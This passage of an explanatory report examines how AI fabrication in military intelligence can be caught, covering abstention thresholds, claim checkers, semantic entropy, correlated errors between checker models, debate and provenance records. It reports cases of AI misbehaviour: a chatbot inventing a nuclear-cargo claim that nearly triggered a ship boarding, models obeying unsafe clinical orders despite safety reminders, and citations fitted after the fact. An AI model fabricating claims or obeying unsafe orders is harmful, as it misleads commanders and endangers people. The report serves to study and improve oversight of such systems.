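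Moving the cut-off doesn't help if the confidence figure can't separate good answers from bad ones, which seems to be the case for questions with false premises. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 500 ordinary questions from an internet forum and 500 that rested on a false assumption. Given one question of each kind, a score based on the model's confidence in its answer would identify the faulty one only 50–58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Asking the model directly about the premise helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and faulty ones 0.84.

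A model may be 95% confident in its explanation of why the Calder Star is carrying missile parts, and no confidence threshold will catch the mistake. More generally, Alansari and Luqman note that methods based on a model's uncertainty often fail when it is confident and wrong. A staff needs both the neutral question and the abstention rule because they address different problems.

### What too much abstention loses

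A high threshold also makes a system withhold some correct answers. In an invented example, a well-calibrated system is asked 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 80% on each of another 30 and 50% on each of the remaining 30.

| Rule | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score if c = 9 | Score if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 77 | 23 | −130 | 54 |
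| Answer above 75% | 70 | 62 | 8 | −10 | 54 |
| Answer above 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 20 | 36 |
| Answer above 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 90% rule is best when c = 9, but it withholds 39 right answers to avoid 21 wrong ones. When c = 1, it scores worse than answering everything. At 99%, the system makes no mistakes but is useless. Analysts would probably stop using it long before the threshold got that high, or switch to a tool that always answers.

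Abstention is worst suited to warnings. A commander would want to know about a 60% chance that a convoy will be attacked, but a system that answers only when it is at least 90% confident would not report it. For such questions the system should report the probability and the evidence for it. Even when the cargo is unknown, a useful reply tells the analyst what is known and what is missing: the port log shows 14 crates, the manifest and the informant's report differ on the cargo, and nobody has photographed the contents.

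### Why a prompt is a request

An instruction in a prompt is more text for the model to continue. It makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, but it can't rule any out. Software that withholds a secret report from the model guarantees that the model won't quote it, while an instruction not to quote it only makes quoting less likely. In the medical test, GPT-5 went along with about 77 of every 1,000 inventions despite an explicit caution.

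Instructions can also conflict, and in a chain of command some come from senior people. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on medical decisions in which someone asks for an unsafe action, like skipping a follow-up blood test. The models chose among four options, two of them unsafe. Some prompts added pressure, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. Others added a reminder to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety.

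The reminder cut unsafe choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across about 10 million answers, and from 46.6% to 24.5% in cases built from real hospital discharge notes. Orders from a superior produced the highest rates, but the difference was small. In the discharge-note cases without the reminder, 48.6% of choices were unsafe under such orders, compared with 44.4% under no pressure. Most of the unsafe obedience therefore came from the request itself, and rank added a little. These were multiple-choice tests of obedience, so they are only indirect evidence on fabrication, but they suggest that models will sometimes follow an order to proceed despite a standing rule to verify.

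The results also varied between models and between runs. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. It also reports that when researchers ran the same prompt ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in 80.4% of cases. In the rest, the category changed between runs, sometimes between safe and unsafe.

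A command can write some of the rules into the standing instructions that precede every question, so that analysts don't have to remember them. Ordinary software can then reject any reply that lacks a section for contrary evidence or cites a report outside the supplied set. This software can reliably enforce the form of an answer, but it cannot judge whether the contrary evidence is any good.

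## Checks by other AI systems

Software can reject a reply that lacks a section for contrary evidence, but judging that evidence requires reading it. A second language model can do some of that reading within seconds. This cross-check catches many of the claims the first model made up, but it is much worse at catching mistakes that both models make. Recent tests show that even models from rival companies share many mistakes.

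### Splitting an answer into claims

The most thorough method takes a draft and the documents behind it, and returns a verdict on each claim. Suppose a summary of the three Calder Star reports contains the sentence "According to the port log, the freighter left Tarn on 3 June with 14 crates of missile parts." A model first splits it into statements that can be right or wrong on their own:

- The freighter left Tarn on 3 June.
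- It carried 14 crates.
- The crates contained missile parts.
- The port log is the source for all of this.

Software then finds a passage for each statement, either by opening the cited report or by searching the archive. A model compares the statement with the passage and classifies the passage as supporting the statement, contradicting it or doing neither. The first two statements pass. The third fails because the informant only linked the crates to a firm that services missiles. The fourth fails because the log doesn't record what was in the crates. A checker that judged the whole sentence at once might have passed the sentence, since most of its content is in the log.

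Each step can go wrong. The splitter may drop a "probably" or turn "an informant claims" into a plain fact, so the checker tests a different statement from the original. The search may miss the right passage, so the checker marks a true statement as unsupported. The verdict may also be wrong, especially when a false statement uses the source's own words.

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) shows that shared wording can mislead a check. Shen tested a shortcut that measures how close each sentence's embedding is to those of the retrieved passages, instead of having a model judge the answer. The test used 5,767 answers by six older models, taken from RAGTruth, a public collection in which people marked every unsupported phrase. Faithful answers should score higher than faulty ones. They did, slightly, for the three Llama 2 models, but the faulty answers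 scored higher for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. One faulty GPT-4 answer, about cleaning a laptop keyboard, got a perfect score because its phrasing closely followed the retrieved text. Only 4.4% of GPT-4's answers were faulty, so the result for that model depends on a small number of cases. Even so, the study is a good reason to have a model read the passage instead of measuring similarity.

### Two systems built for defence users

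HemingwAI, a claim checker made by the US contractor ASRC Federal, works with any language model and can run on networks cut off from the internet. Adams and Banerjee (2026) describe it in *HemingwAI*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. The system breaks a response into short claims, retrieves reference passages for each from a store of approved documents, and labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A small language model also rates the whole response for relevance, completeness and subjectivity. The user sees supported claims in green and contradicted claims in yellow, with links to the exact page.

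During a live demonstration, a model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked this as a contradiction and pointed to the paragraph with the correct term, Priority Intelligence Requirements. Claim checking works best on this kind of error because the correct answer can be found in a single official document.

For a broader test, the company used HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 questions with answers, each with a reference passage and a label showing whether the answer is hallucinated. The developers loaded the passages into HemingwAI and compared its verdicts with those of Llama 3.2, a small open model, working alone. HemingwAI was 11–21% more accurate across random runs of 100 samples.

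This result is real but limited. In a run of 100, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, so much of the spread between 11% and 21% could be chance. The store also held the right passage for every question, which an intelligence archive often won't. The paper describes the baseline as a judgment on the question and answer, and doesn't mention the passage. If Llama 3.2 had to judge from memory, part of the gain came from having the documents.

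The company then ran a pilot on public Army manuals, each several hundred pages long. Its own military experts asked the system typical questions and reported that its verdicts agreed well with theirs. Adams and Banerjee do not say how many false claims the system missed or how many true ones it flagged. The pilot did improve the product. Early versions named only the manual, and the experts insisted on page numbers.

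HemingwAI's "confidence score" is the share of an answer's claims that the system found support for. In one example, it verified 18 of 22 claims and displayed a confidence of 81.8%. The score treats all claims as equally important, so it would be the same even if one of the four unverified claims were the location of the target. An answer copied faithfully from an outdated record would score 100%, because the score doesn't measure whether the record is still correct.

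The relevance rating could mislead too. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, had AI judges rate the written answers of 15 models. Models that scored higher for relevance tended to score lower for correctness (rank correlation −0.46).

RAG-Verification, made by the US company Primer for Army and intelligence users, also corrects the errors it finds. *Introducing RAG-Verification*, a paper by Bohannon, Primer's vice president for data science, describes how it works. The system splits an answer into claims. For each claim, it gives a model the question, the full answer, the claim and the sources cited for it. The model returns yes or no with an explanation. If a claim fails, the system sends the explanation to the writing model, which rewrites only the faulty sentences. The system then checks the whole text again. Primer decided against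 deleting faulty sentences because a deletion can change the meaning of a paragraph. Most corrections succeed on the first attempt, and the most attempts Primer had seen was six.

Bohannon claims that this lowers the error rate from roughly 10% to 0.1%, but gives no test set or method. Primer's *Hard vs. soft RAG fails* (2024), an earlier blog post, claims that the system cut the rate "in half", which from 10% would leave 5%, or 50 times the later figure. The system may have improved, or the company may have counted differently. To get from 10% to 0.1%, the system has to catch and repair 99 of every 100 errors. Rewriting stops once the checker finds no more errors, so any error it can't recognise stays in the text. If Primer used the same checker to count the remaining errors, the count would be close to zero however many there were. The 0.1% figure is therefore a vendor's claim and a poor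 basis for planning.

Primer's distinction between hard and soft fails is more useful. A hard fail changes what the source reports, for instance by reversing which country's special forces helped the other's. A soft fail adds something the source does not state, even if it is true. The system flags both, which is useful because an addition that seems correct can be wrong. In the blog post's example of a harmless soft fail, a model explains that "the SBS" is Ukraine's special forces, and the post calls this correct, but the SBS is Britain's Special Boat Service. The error may be deliberate, since a footnote says Primer hid one inconsistency in the post for readers to find. The drawback of this strictness is that the system will also flag sound inferences.

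### Asking the same model again

A staff can also check for fabrication without documents by asking a model the same question several times. Answers the model has learned tend to stay the same, while fabricated ones tend to vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.

The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues set out in *Nature* in 2024. It takes a question and returns a number for how much the answers differ in meaning. The model answers perhaps ten times, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can vary. Another model then groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "at Velm bridge" and "beside the bridge at Velm" count as one. If p is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is

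H = −Σ p × log₂ p

If six of ten answers place the air-defence battery at Velm bridge, three at the sawmill and one at the quarry, H is about 1.3. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give about 3.3. The staff chooses a threshold and has a person review any result above it.

The entropy measures consistency, so it misses any error the model makes every time. If the search keeps returning the old weekly summary, all ten answers will be Velm bridge and the entropy will be zero, even though the battery has left. The method also raises false alarms on questions with several right answers, such as where a brigade has launchers. It stops working at temperature zero, which a staff may have chosen to get stable replies.

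In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared twelve detectors on answers based on retrieved documents, using RAGTruth, HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles) and DelucionQA (questions about car manuals). The table shows how often each detector would pick out the faulty answer from a random pair of one faulty and one sound answer, where guessing would score 50%. Each column covers one of the three small models the team used, and the scores are averages over the three datasets.

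| Detector | What it does | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Compares repeated answers | 65.5% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Semantic entropy | Groups repeated answers by meaning | 66.8% | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| RefChecker | Checks claims against documents | 74.4% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| RAGAS | Checks claims against documents | 75.9% | 74.3% | 76.9% |
| Jia and colleagues' method | Checks names, numbers and phrases, after special training | 84.7% | 79.6% | 87.6% |

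Checking against documents beats asking repeated questions by eight or nine points, as expected when the documents are available. The team's own method scored best, so an independent test would be useful. The models are old and small, and current ones may be better checkers. Even the best method would still rank the faulty answer higher between one time in eight and one time in five.

Results also vary with the dataset. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3.5 on 989 RAGTruth answers, about half of them faulty. It put more than four fifths of the answers in one class, and about 53% of those labels were correct, hardly better than if it had given every answer the same label. On another dataset, Dolly-15k, the share of the target class that SelfCheckGPT found fell from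 93% to 32%. A detector that a command buys for its published score will probably score differently on the command's own reports.

### What a flag is worth

Even a checker with a high detection score can send reviewers mostly false alarms, because most claims in a decent draft are true. In an invented example, a set of summaries contains 200 claims, of which 10 are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It therefore flags 8 false claims and 19 true ones, so only 30% of its 27 flags are correct. Two false claims remain among the 173 it did not flag. The error rate is 5% in the full set and 1.2% in the unflagged text, a substantial improvement that requires reviewers to check 27 claims by hand.

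As the writing model makes fewer false claims, a larger share of the checker's flags will be false alarms. If 2 of 200 claims were false instead of 10, the same checker would raise about 21 flags, and fewer than two of them would point to real errors. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop looking closely.

A second checker with the same rates helps, but it helps less if it misses the same claims as the first. The table assumes that the two checkers' false alarms are independent.

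| Arrangement | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are real | False claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 8 | 19 | 30% | 2 |
| Two independent checkers, either can flag | 9.6 | 36.1 | 21% | 0.4 |
| Second checker misses half of what the first missed, either can flag | 9 | 36.1 | 20% | 1 |
| Two independent checkers, both must flag | 6.4 | 1.9 | 77% | 3.6 |

Two false claims got past the first checker. An independent second checker misses 20% of those, leaving 0.4 on average. If it misses half of them, one false claim remains, and the staff still has to work through 45 flags. Requiring both checkers to flag a claim makes each flag much more likely to be correct, but lets through nearly twice as many false claims as a single checker. This might be acceptable for a routine summary, but it is a poor fit for a target file.

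### Asking a different model

The evidence suggests that buying the second check from a different company does less to make it independent than a staff might hope, because two models tend to make mistakes on the same items. These mistakes are called correlated errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests to measure how often models make the same mistakes. On Helm, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other leaderboard, run by the company HuggingFace, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared somewhat more of their wrong answers, and pairs of highly accurate models also shared more. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers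 to grade another model, wrong answers that the two shared counted as right.

An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), reported that all 37 models in one comparison failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

Manrique and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer models answering 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law without documents. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If the models had the same average accuracy, about 75%, but made their errors independently, a majority vote would have been right on nearly every question.

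Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this as a sign that the answer can usually be found within the group. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since 15 random guessers choosing among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Flaws in the questions also caused some of the shared failures. A few questions depended on a government resolution that nobody had given the models, and one contained a misprint. Missing documents could cause the same problem for a military staff, because several models that lack the same report will probably all guess.

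*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the study closest to claim checking. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent errors would have produced less than one case in which all nine were wrong. On 29 of those 51 pairs, the models all gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous verdicts were therefore right on 290 of 319 pairs, or 90.9%, compared with the 99.99% expected if errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree, so some of the models' errors are defensible readings.

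Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The newest models are more accurate but no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers in 400 cases. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. If that figure applies to pairs of models that each err about 8% of the time, then when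 one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. In the example of 200 claims, a second checker with that much overlap would leave 1.2 false claims instead of 0.4. Most of the cases tested which answer was better overall rather than whether a fact was true, so the overlap in fact-checking could be larger or smaller.

Hossain and colleagues found that using models from different companies made almost no difference to the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Such a model would still repeat roughly 45% of a frontier model's errors and dispute about a third of its correct verdicts. A vote of eleven mixed models was right 91.5% of the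 time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

The overlap could come from shared training or from shared input. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a test in which three language models judged 84 items that a model built to score texts against written criteria had confidently gotten wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. One explanation in the paper is that the criteria, applied to the text, pointed clearly to one answer, so every model reached it. A clearly written but wrong intelligence report would similarly lead different models to the same error.

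Before relying on a second checker, a staff can measure how much its errors overlap with those of the first. It could plant 500 false claims in old summaries, imitating mistakes that models really make, and run both checkers. Suppose the first misses 100 claims and the second catches about 80% of all 500. If the second catches 80 of the 100 that the first missed, their errors are close to independent. If it catches only 40 of them, it adds half as much protection as its overall score suggests. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors and choose a voting rule.

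### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a third model, decides between them. One model might argue that the air-defence battery is still at Velm bridge and cite the weekly summary. The other has to argue that it has moved, so it searches for evidence of a move and may find the intercept about "umbrellas" and the note explaining the slang. Each model can then rebut the other. The debate produces a verdict and a list of the disputed points with sources. The list is probably more valuable to an analyst than the verdict.

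Debate has an advantage over voting because one model with the right document can win against any number of models without it. Assigning roles also makes at least one model look for contrary evidence, which a model answering normally might leave out.

Assigning a model to attack a claim can also do harm, because the model will write a fluent case even when the claim is true, and a judge who can't check the details may believe it. Software can limit this by confirming that every quotation appears in the cited report, though it can't tell whether the quotation is out of context. A model acting as judge has its own misconceptions, and the work on correlated errors suggests that the debaters will often share them.

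In looser versions, several models read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree. This erases the original disagreement, which is the most useful signal, so a staff using such a system should keep the first answers as well as the final one.

### Errors that agreement cannot reveal

When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and a person should check the analysis. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that the analysis is correct if they have much in common, such as training data or source documents, because they may then make the same mistake.

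None of the methods in this section, including repeated questions and debate, can catch an outdated record like the Minab entry, because every model would start from the same entry. Palantir's re-checking functions in Maven have the same limit if they use only the old record. The methods would also miss a well-made planted report, or several reports with one hidden origin.

Models also agree when they share a gap, such as the image report from Harsk that the analyst isn't cleared to see.

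A false assumption in the question can spread the same way. RAG-Verification gives its checking model the claim, the original question and the full answer, which helps the model work out what "it" or "the operation" refers to. But if the question assumes that the Calder Star carries missile parts, the checker receives that assumption too. It would be safer to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, then show the checker only the claim and the source.

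Claim-by-claim checks also miss omissions, but a staff can look for these by listing the ideas in the source report and checking whether each appears in the summary. Manrique and colleagues used a similar method to grade written answers. A model split each expert's reference answer into separate ideas, marked the essential ones, and looked for them in the answers under test. With the first warehouse report, the model would list "the trucks carried a relief agency's markings" as an idea and find no match in the summary. This works only if the model rates the markings as important, and two models with the same blind spot would both leave them off the list.

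Having more models read the same file will not help catch the other errors. Catching them requires something none of the models had, such as a new satellite image, the date someone last examined the site, or a colleague with wider access.

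## Source citations, labels and the record of what the AI did

An officer who receives a report can test a claim in it only by finding out where the claim came from and what people or software did to it. Analysts call this history provenance. In spring 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a report. Its readers learned only very late that a chatbot had supplied the central claim.

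### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September. During the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs US commando forces, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest (cargo list) of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to write up this conclusion in the format of an ordinary intelligence report, then circulated it.

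Military officials treated the report as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* relays the accounts of four sources who told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called the operation off. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a ...".

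CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that the chatbot may or may not have been GenAI.mil. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or on whether the analyst knew about the error. It is also unclear whether officials looked again because a rule required it, which would mean the system worked, though only just, or because somebody happened to have doubts, which would mean the error was caught by luck.

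In most retellings, the chatbot combined the open and secret sources, which suggests that it could search government holdings by itself. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it the mixture. This difference matters for prevention because it determines whether investigators would need to know what the chatbot retrieved or what the analyst chose to paste in.

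The whole account comes from people CNN did not name. Nearly all of the dozens of outlets that have repeated it draw on the same CNN article, so their reports do not confirm it, just as the retellings of one phone call did not confirm that the battery was at Orlen.

There seems to be no official account of what happened. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not reply to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to this case and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the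 material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. On 29 October two House Democrats cited the ship in a letter asking President Trump for a briefing on the use of AI chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

One of CNN's sources said similar fabrications had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since the tools spread, but did not say how many.

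### How a standard format removes doubt

The analyst used AI the second time only to lay out the chatbot's mistaken result properly. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the resulting document as the kind that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Over the years, officers learn that a report with the usual headings and phrasing normally comes from an analyst who read the sources, and that a supervisor has often questioned the analyst. Few officers have time to repeat that work, so they take the format as a sign that somebody did it.

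This habit was reasonable when a well-formed report took a trained person an hour to produce. A language model can now format any text the same way in seconds. An officer who saw the cargo claim in a chat window would probably have asked how the chatbot knew. The claim had no more evidence behind it in a standard report, but without the chat window, the reader lost the most obvious reason to ask.

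Suppose reports are right 95% of the time when their writers checked the sources and 60% of the time when they didn't (both figures are invented). If one report in ten is unchecked, 91.5% of all reports are right, and readers may not notice the change. If half are unchecked, the figure falls to 77.5%. Checked and unchecked reports look the same, so readers discover the decline only when decisions based on the reports go wrong. Marking the unchecked reports would let readers keep trusting the others.

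Factors other than the report's format probably contributed. The United States was at war with the stated aim of keeping nuclear weapons from Iran, so a report of nuclear components at sea would have alarmed officers whatever its format. Several of CNN's sources also described pressure on analysts to produce and share intelligence faster, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a detailed Romanian retelling. Nobody has published an account by the officers who read the report, so how much each cause contributed is a guess.

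### What the US standards already required

US Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis, and Directive 206 sets out how analysts must document their sources. Both texts date largely from 2015, and neither mentions language models.

Under Directive 206, writers must cite the reporting behind their analysis in endnotes, so that a reader with the right clearances can find it. They also add source descriptors, short notes on anything that affects a source's quality, such as its age, its access to the facts or a motive to deceive. Four of the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203 apply directly to the ship.

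| Requirement | What the ship report would have contained | Would it have exposed the false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the reporting (206) | Endnotes leading to the manifest intelligence and the intercepts | Probably, if a reader opened them and knew what the listed goods were |
| Describe the quality of sources and methods (203) | A statement that a chatbot had combined the sources | Not by itself, but it would have given readers a reason to check |
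| Separate information from judgement (203) | What the manifest listed, then what the analyst concluded from it | Probably, because readers could have seen the gap between the two |
| Explain uncertainty (203) | How likely the conclusion was, and why | Only if the analyst had doubts |
| Analyse alternatives (203) | Other cargoes that fitted the same evidence | Possibly |

The answers in the last column are tentative because the real cargo is unknown. If the manifest listed frozen fish, anyone who opened it would have seen the mistake. If it listed vacuum pumps, which food factories and uranium enrichment plants both use, the citation would have been genuine and only a specialist could have judged the conclusion.

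It is also unclear how far the directives applied. They cover finished analysis that intelligence agencies distribute, while a short report from a military command can count as raw reporting, which has looser rules. They work mainly through training and reviews of past products, which can improve future reports but won't stop a flawed one from going out. According to Gulf News, the three senators wrote that strong tradecraft standards should ensure that no distributed report contains AI-generated errors, but a written standard can't ensure that unless someone applies it before the report is distributed.

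A later rule did address AI directly: the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden administration published in October 2024 alongside National Security Memorandum 25. It prohibited, among other uses of AI, distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers that it was. The ship report comes close to fitting that description, although "solely" could be disputed because the manifest and the intercepts were real sources and only the conclusion came from the chatbot. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, a decision the senators criticised in their letter.

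### How often AI citations fail

Requiring citations helps less than it used to, because a language model that can format text as a report can also fill in the endnotes. Citations from these models are often wrong, and the errors follow a pattern that makes review harder.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the answers of four AI search engines against the pages they cited. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. If each citation had a 74.5% chance of supporting its sentence and errors were independent, all eight citations in a report would do so less than one time in ten. Answers that people rated more useful tended to have worse citations. One likely reason is that models cite a page more accurately when they copy closely from it,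 but the result reads less smoothly.

Those search engines are long out of date, but later tests found similar problems. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o answered medical questions with web search, the cited source didn't support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers to news questions, and 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems. The 30% and 31% figures can't be compared directly because the first counts statements and the second counts whole answers.

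Better search prevents most invented references, which are easier to fix, but leaves many claims that the cited source does not support, as the test by Fan and colleagues showed. None of these tests used intelligence reports. A military archive would remove some causes of error, such as dead links and paywalls, but add others, such as jargon and scanned pages.

A citation can also support a claim but mislead readers about how the model reached it. Some systems write an answer first and then look for a supporting document, as Magesh and colleagues suspected of Westlaw's tool. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) estimated that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were of this kind. This does little harm to someone checking a single claim, because the passage does support it. But it can mislead an investigator who wants to know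 why the model made the claim, since the model may not have used the cited document.

Even bad citations seem to increase readers' trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with no citations, relevant citations or random ones. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but those who opened the citations trusted the answers less. So an unopened endnote, like the standard format, can make readers think a claim has been checked when it may not have been.

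### A record that a reader can use

A workable record has four parts:

- For every claim that matters, the exact passage that supports it, and not only the document's title.
- A label on text that an AI system produced, with the job it did: found, translated, inferred, drafted or reformatted.
- The saved prompts, the full replies, the documents the system retrieved, and the model's name and version.
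- The name of a person who opened the source and compared it with the claim, with the date.

The quoted passage saves the reader from searching a 60-page document for one line. It also makes a missing source obvious, because an analyst who could otherwise cite a report vaguely would have no sentence to quote.

The label has to cover every step, not just the last. In the ship case, a note reading "AI used for formatting" would have described the second step accurately but hidden the first, in which the chatbot produced the conclusion. The label should also be attached to the paragraph itself, because a label that appears only on the cover page is lost when someone pastes the paragraph into a briefing slide.

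Saved prompts let an investigator find out how an error arose. If the ship analyst's first question is on file, the investigator can see whether the analyst asked what the cargo was or asked about nuclear components. According to FedScoop, the National Archives, which sets record-keeping rules for federal agencies, already says agencies should record their use of AI and its results when they rely on them to make decisions. Saving the prompt alone is not enough, because the same prompt can produce a different answer on the next run, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. The saved files may contain secrets from several sources, so they need at least as much protection as the documents that went into them.

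Naming a person is the part most likely to become a formality. Software can partly guard against this by comparing the name with the archive's access log, which shows whether that person opened the document but not whether they read it carefully.

### One sentence marked up

Suppose that a cleared analyst can see all the reports on the air-defence battery, including the image from Harsk. A model drafts this sentence: "The 14th Brigade's air-defence battery moved to the sawmill at Harsk on the night of 9 June." The record for it might look like this (all details are fictional):

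| Words in the sentence | Source passage | What the AI did | Opened by | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 14th Brigade's air-defence battery | Slang note: the brigade's officers call their launchers umbrellas | Found the note and inferred the link | Sgt Dunn, 14 June | Supported, if the slang hasn't changed since last year |
| moved on the night of 9 June | Intercept, 9 June: "the umbrellas go to the sawmill tonight" | Inferred | Sgt Dunn, 14 June | The officer describes a plan; nothing shows that the move took place that night |
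| to the sawmill at Harsk | Image report, 11 June: launch vehicles beside a sawmill at Harsk | Found | Capt Ruiz, 14 June | Vehicles were there on 11 June; the image does not identify their unit |

Below the table, the record would give the model's name and version, the time of the run, and a file number for the prompt, the reply and the retrieved passages.

The markup shows that the date is based on an intention and that no single report places this battery at Harsk, although the sentence looked like a plain fact and each of its parts has a real source. Sergeant Dunn would rewrite it as "By 11 June the 14th Brigade's air-defence battery had probably moved to the sawmill at Harsk." Under Directive 203, "probably" means a likelihood of 55–80%, so the commander also learns roughly how sure the analyst is. If the report goes to people without access to the image, the third row's entry has to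 stay in a restricted copy. The general version should at least include a note that a restricted source exists, if the custodian allows it.

If it takes two minutes to open a source and compare it with a claim, checking a report with 40 claims would take 80 minutes, much more than the 18 or so that the Army's drafting agent saved on a spot report. Checking only the five claims on which the decision depends would take ten minutes. Software can do much of the rest, such as saving the prompt, the model version and the retrieved passages. It can also suggest the source passage for a claim, as claim-checking systems already do, but a person still has to read the passage before accepting it.

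### Whether labels change what readers do

Labelling a headline as AI-generated makes readers slightly more sceptical of it but doesn't help them tell whether it is true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested such labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and less worth sharing. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, and it was much the same for true and false headlines. Many participants assumed that an AI system had written the whole article with no human involved. When the researchers explained that the AI had only a limited role, the scepticism went away.

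Other evidence suggests that labelling an argument as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the three groups, although most people believed the labels. The two experiments measured different things, so people may rate a labelled headline as less accurate and still find a labelled argument convincing. An intelligence assessment is more like an argument than a headline.

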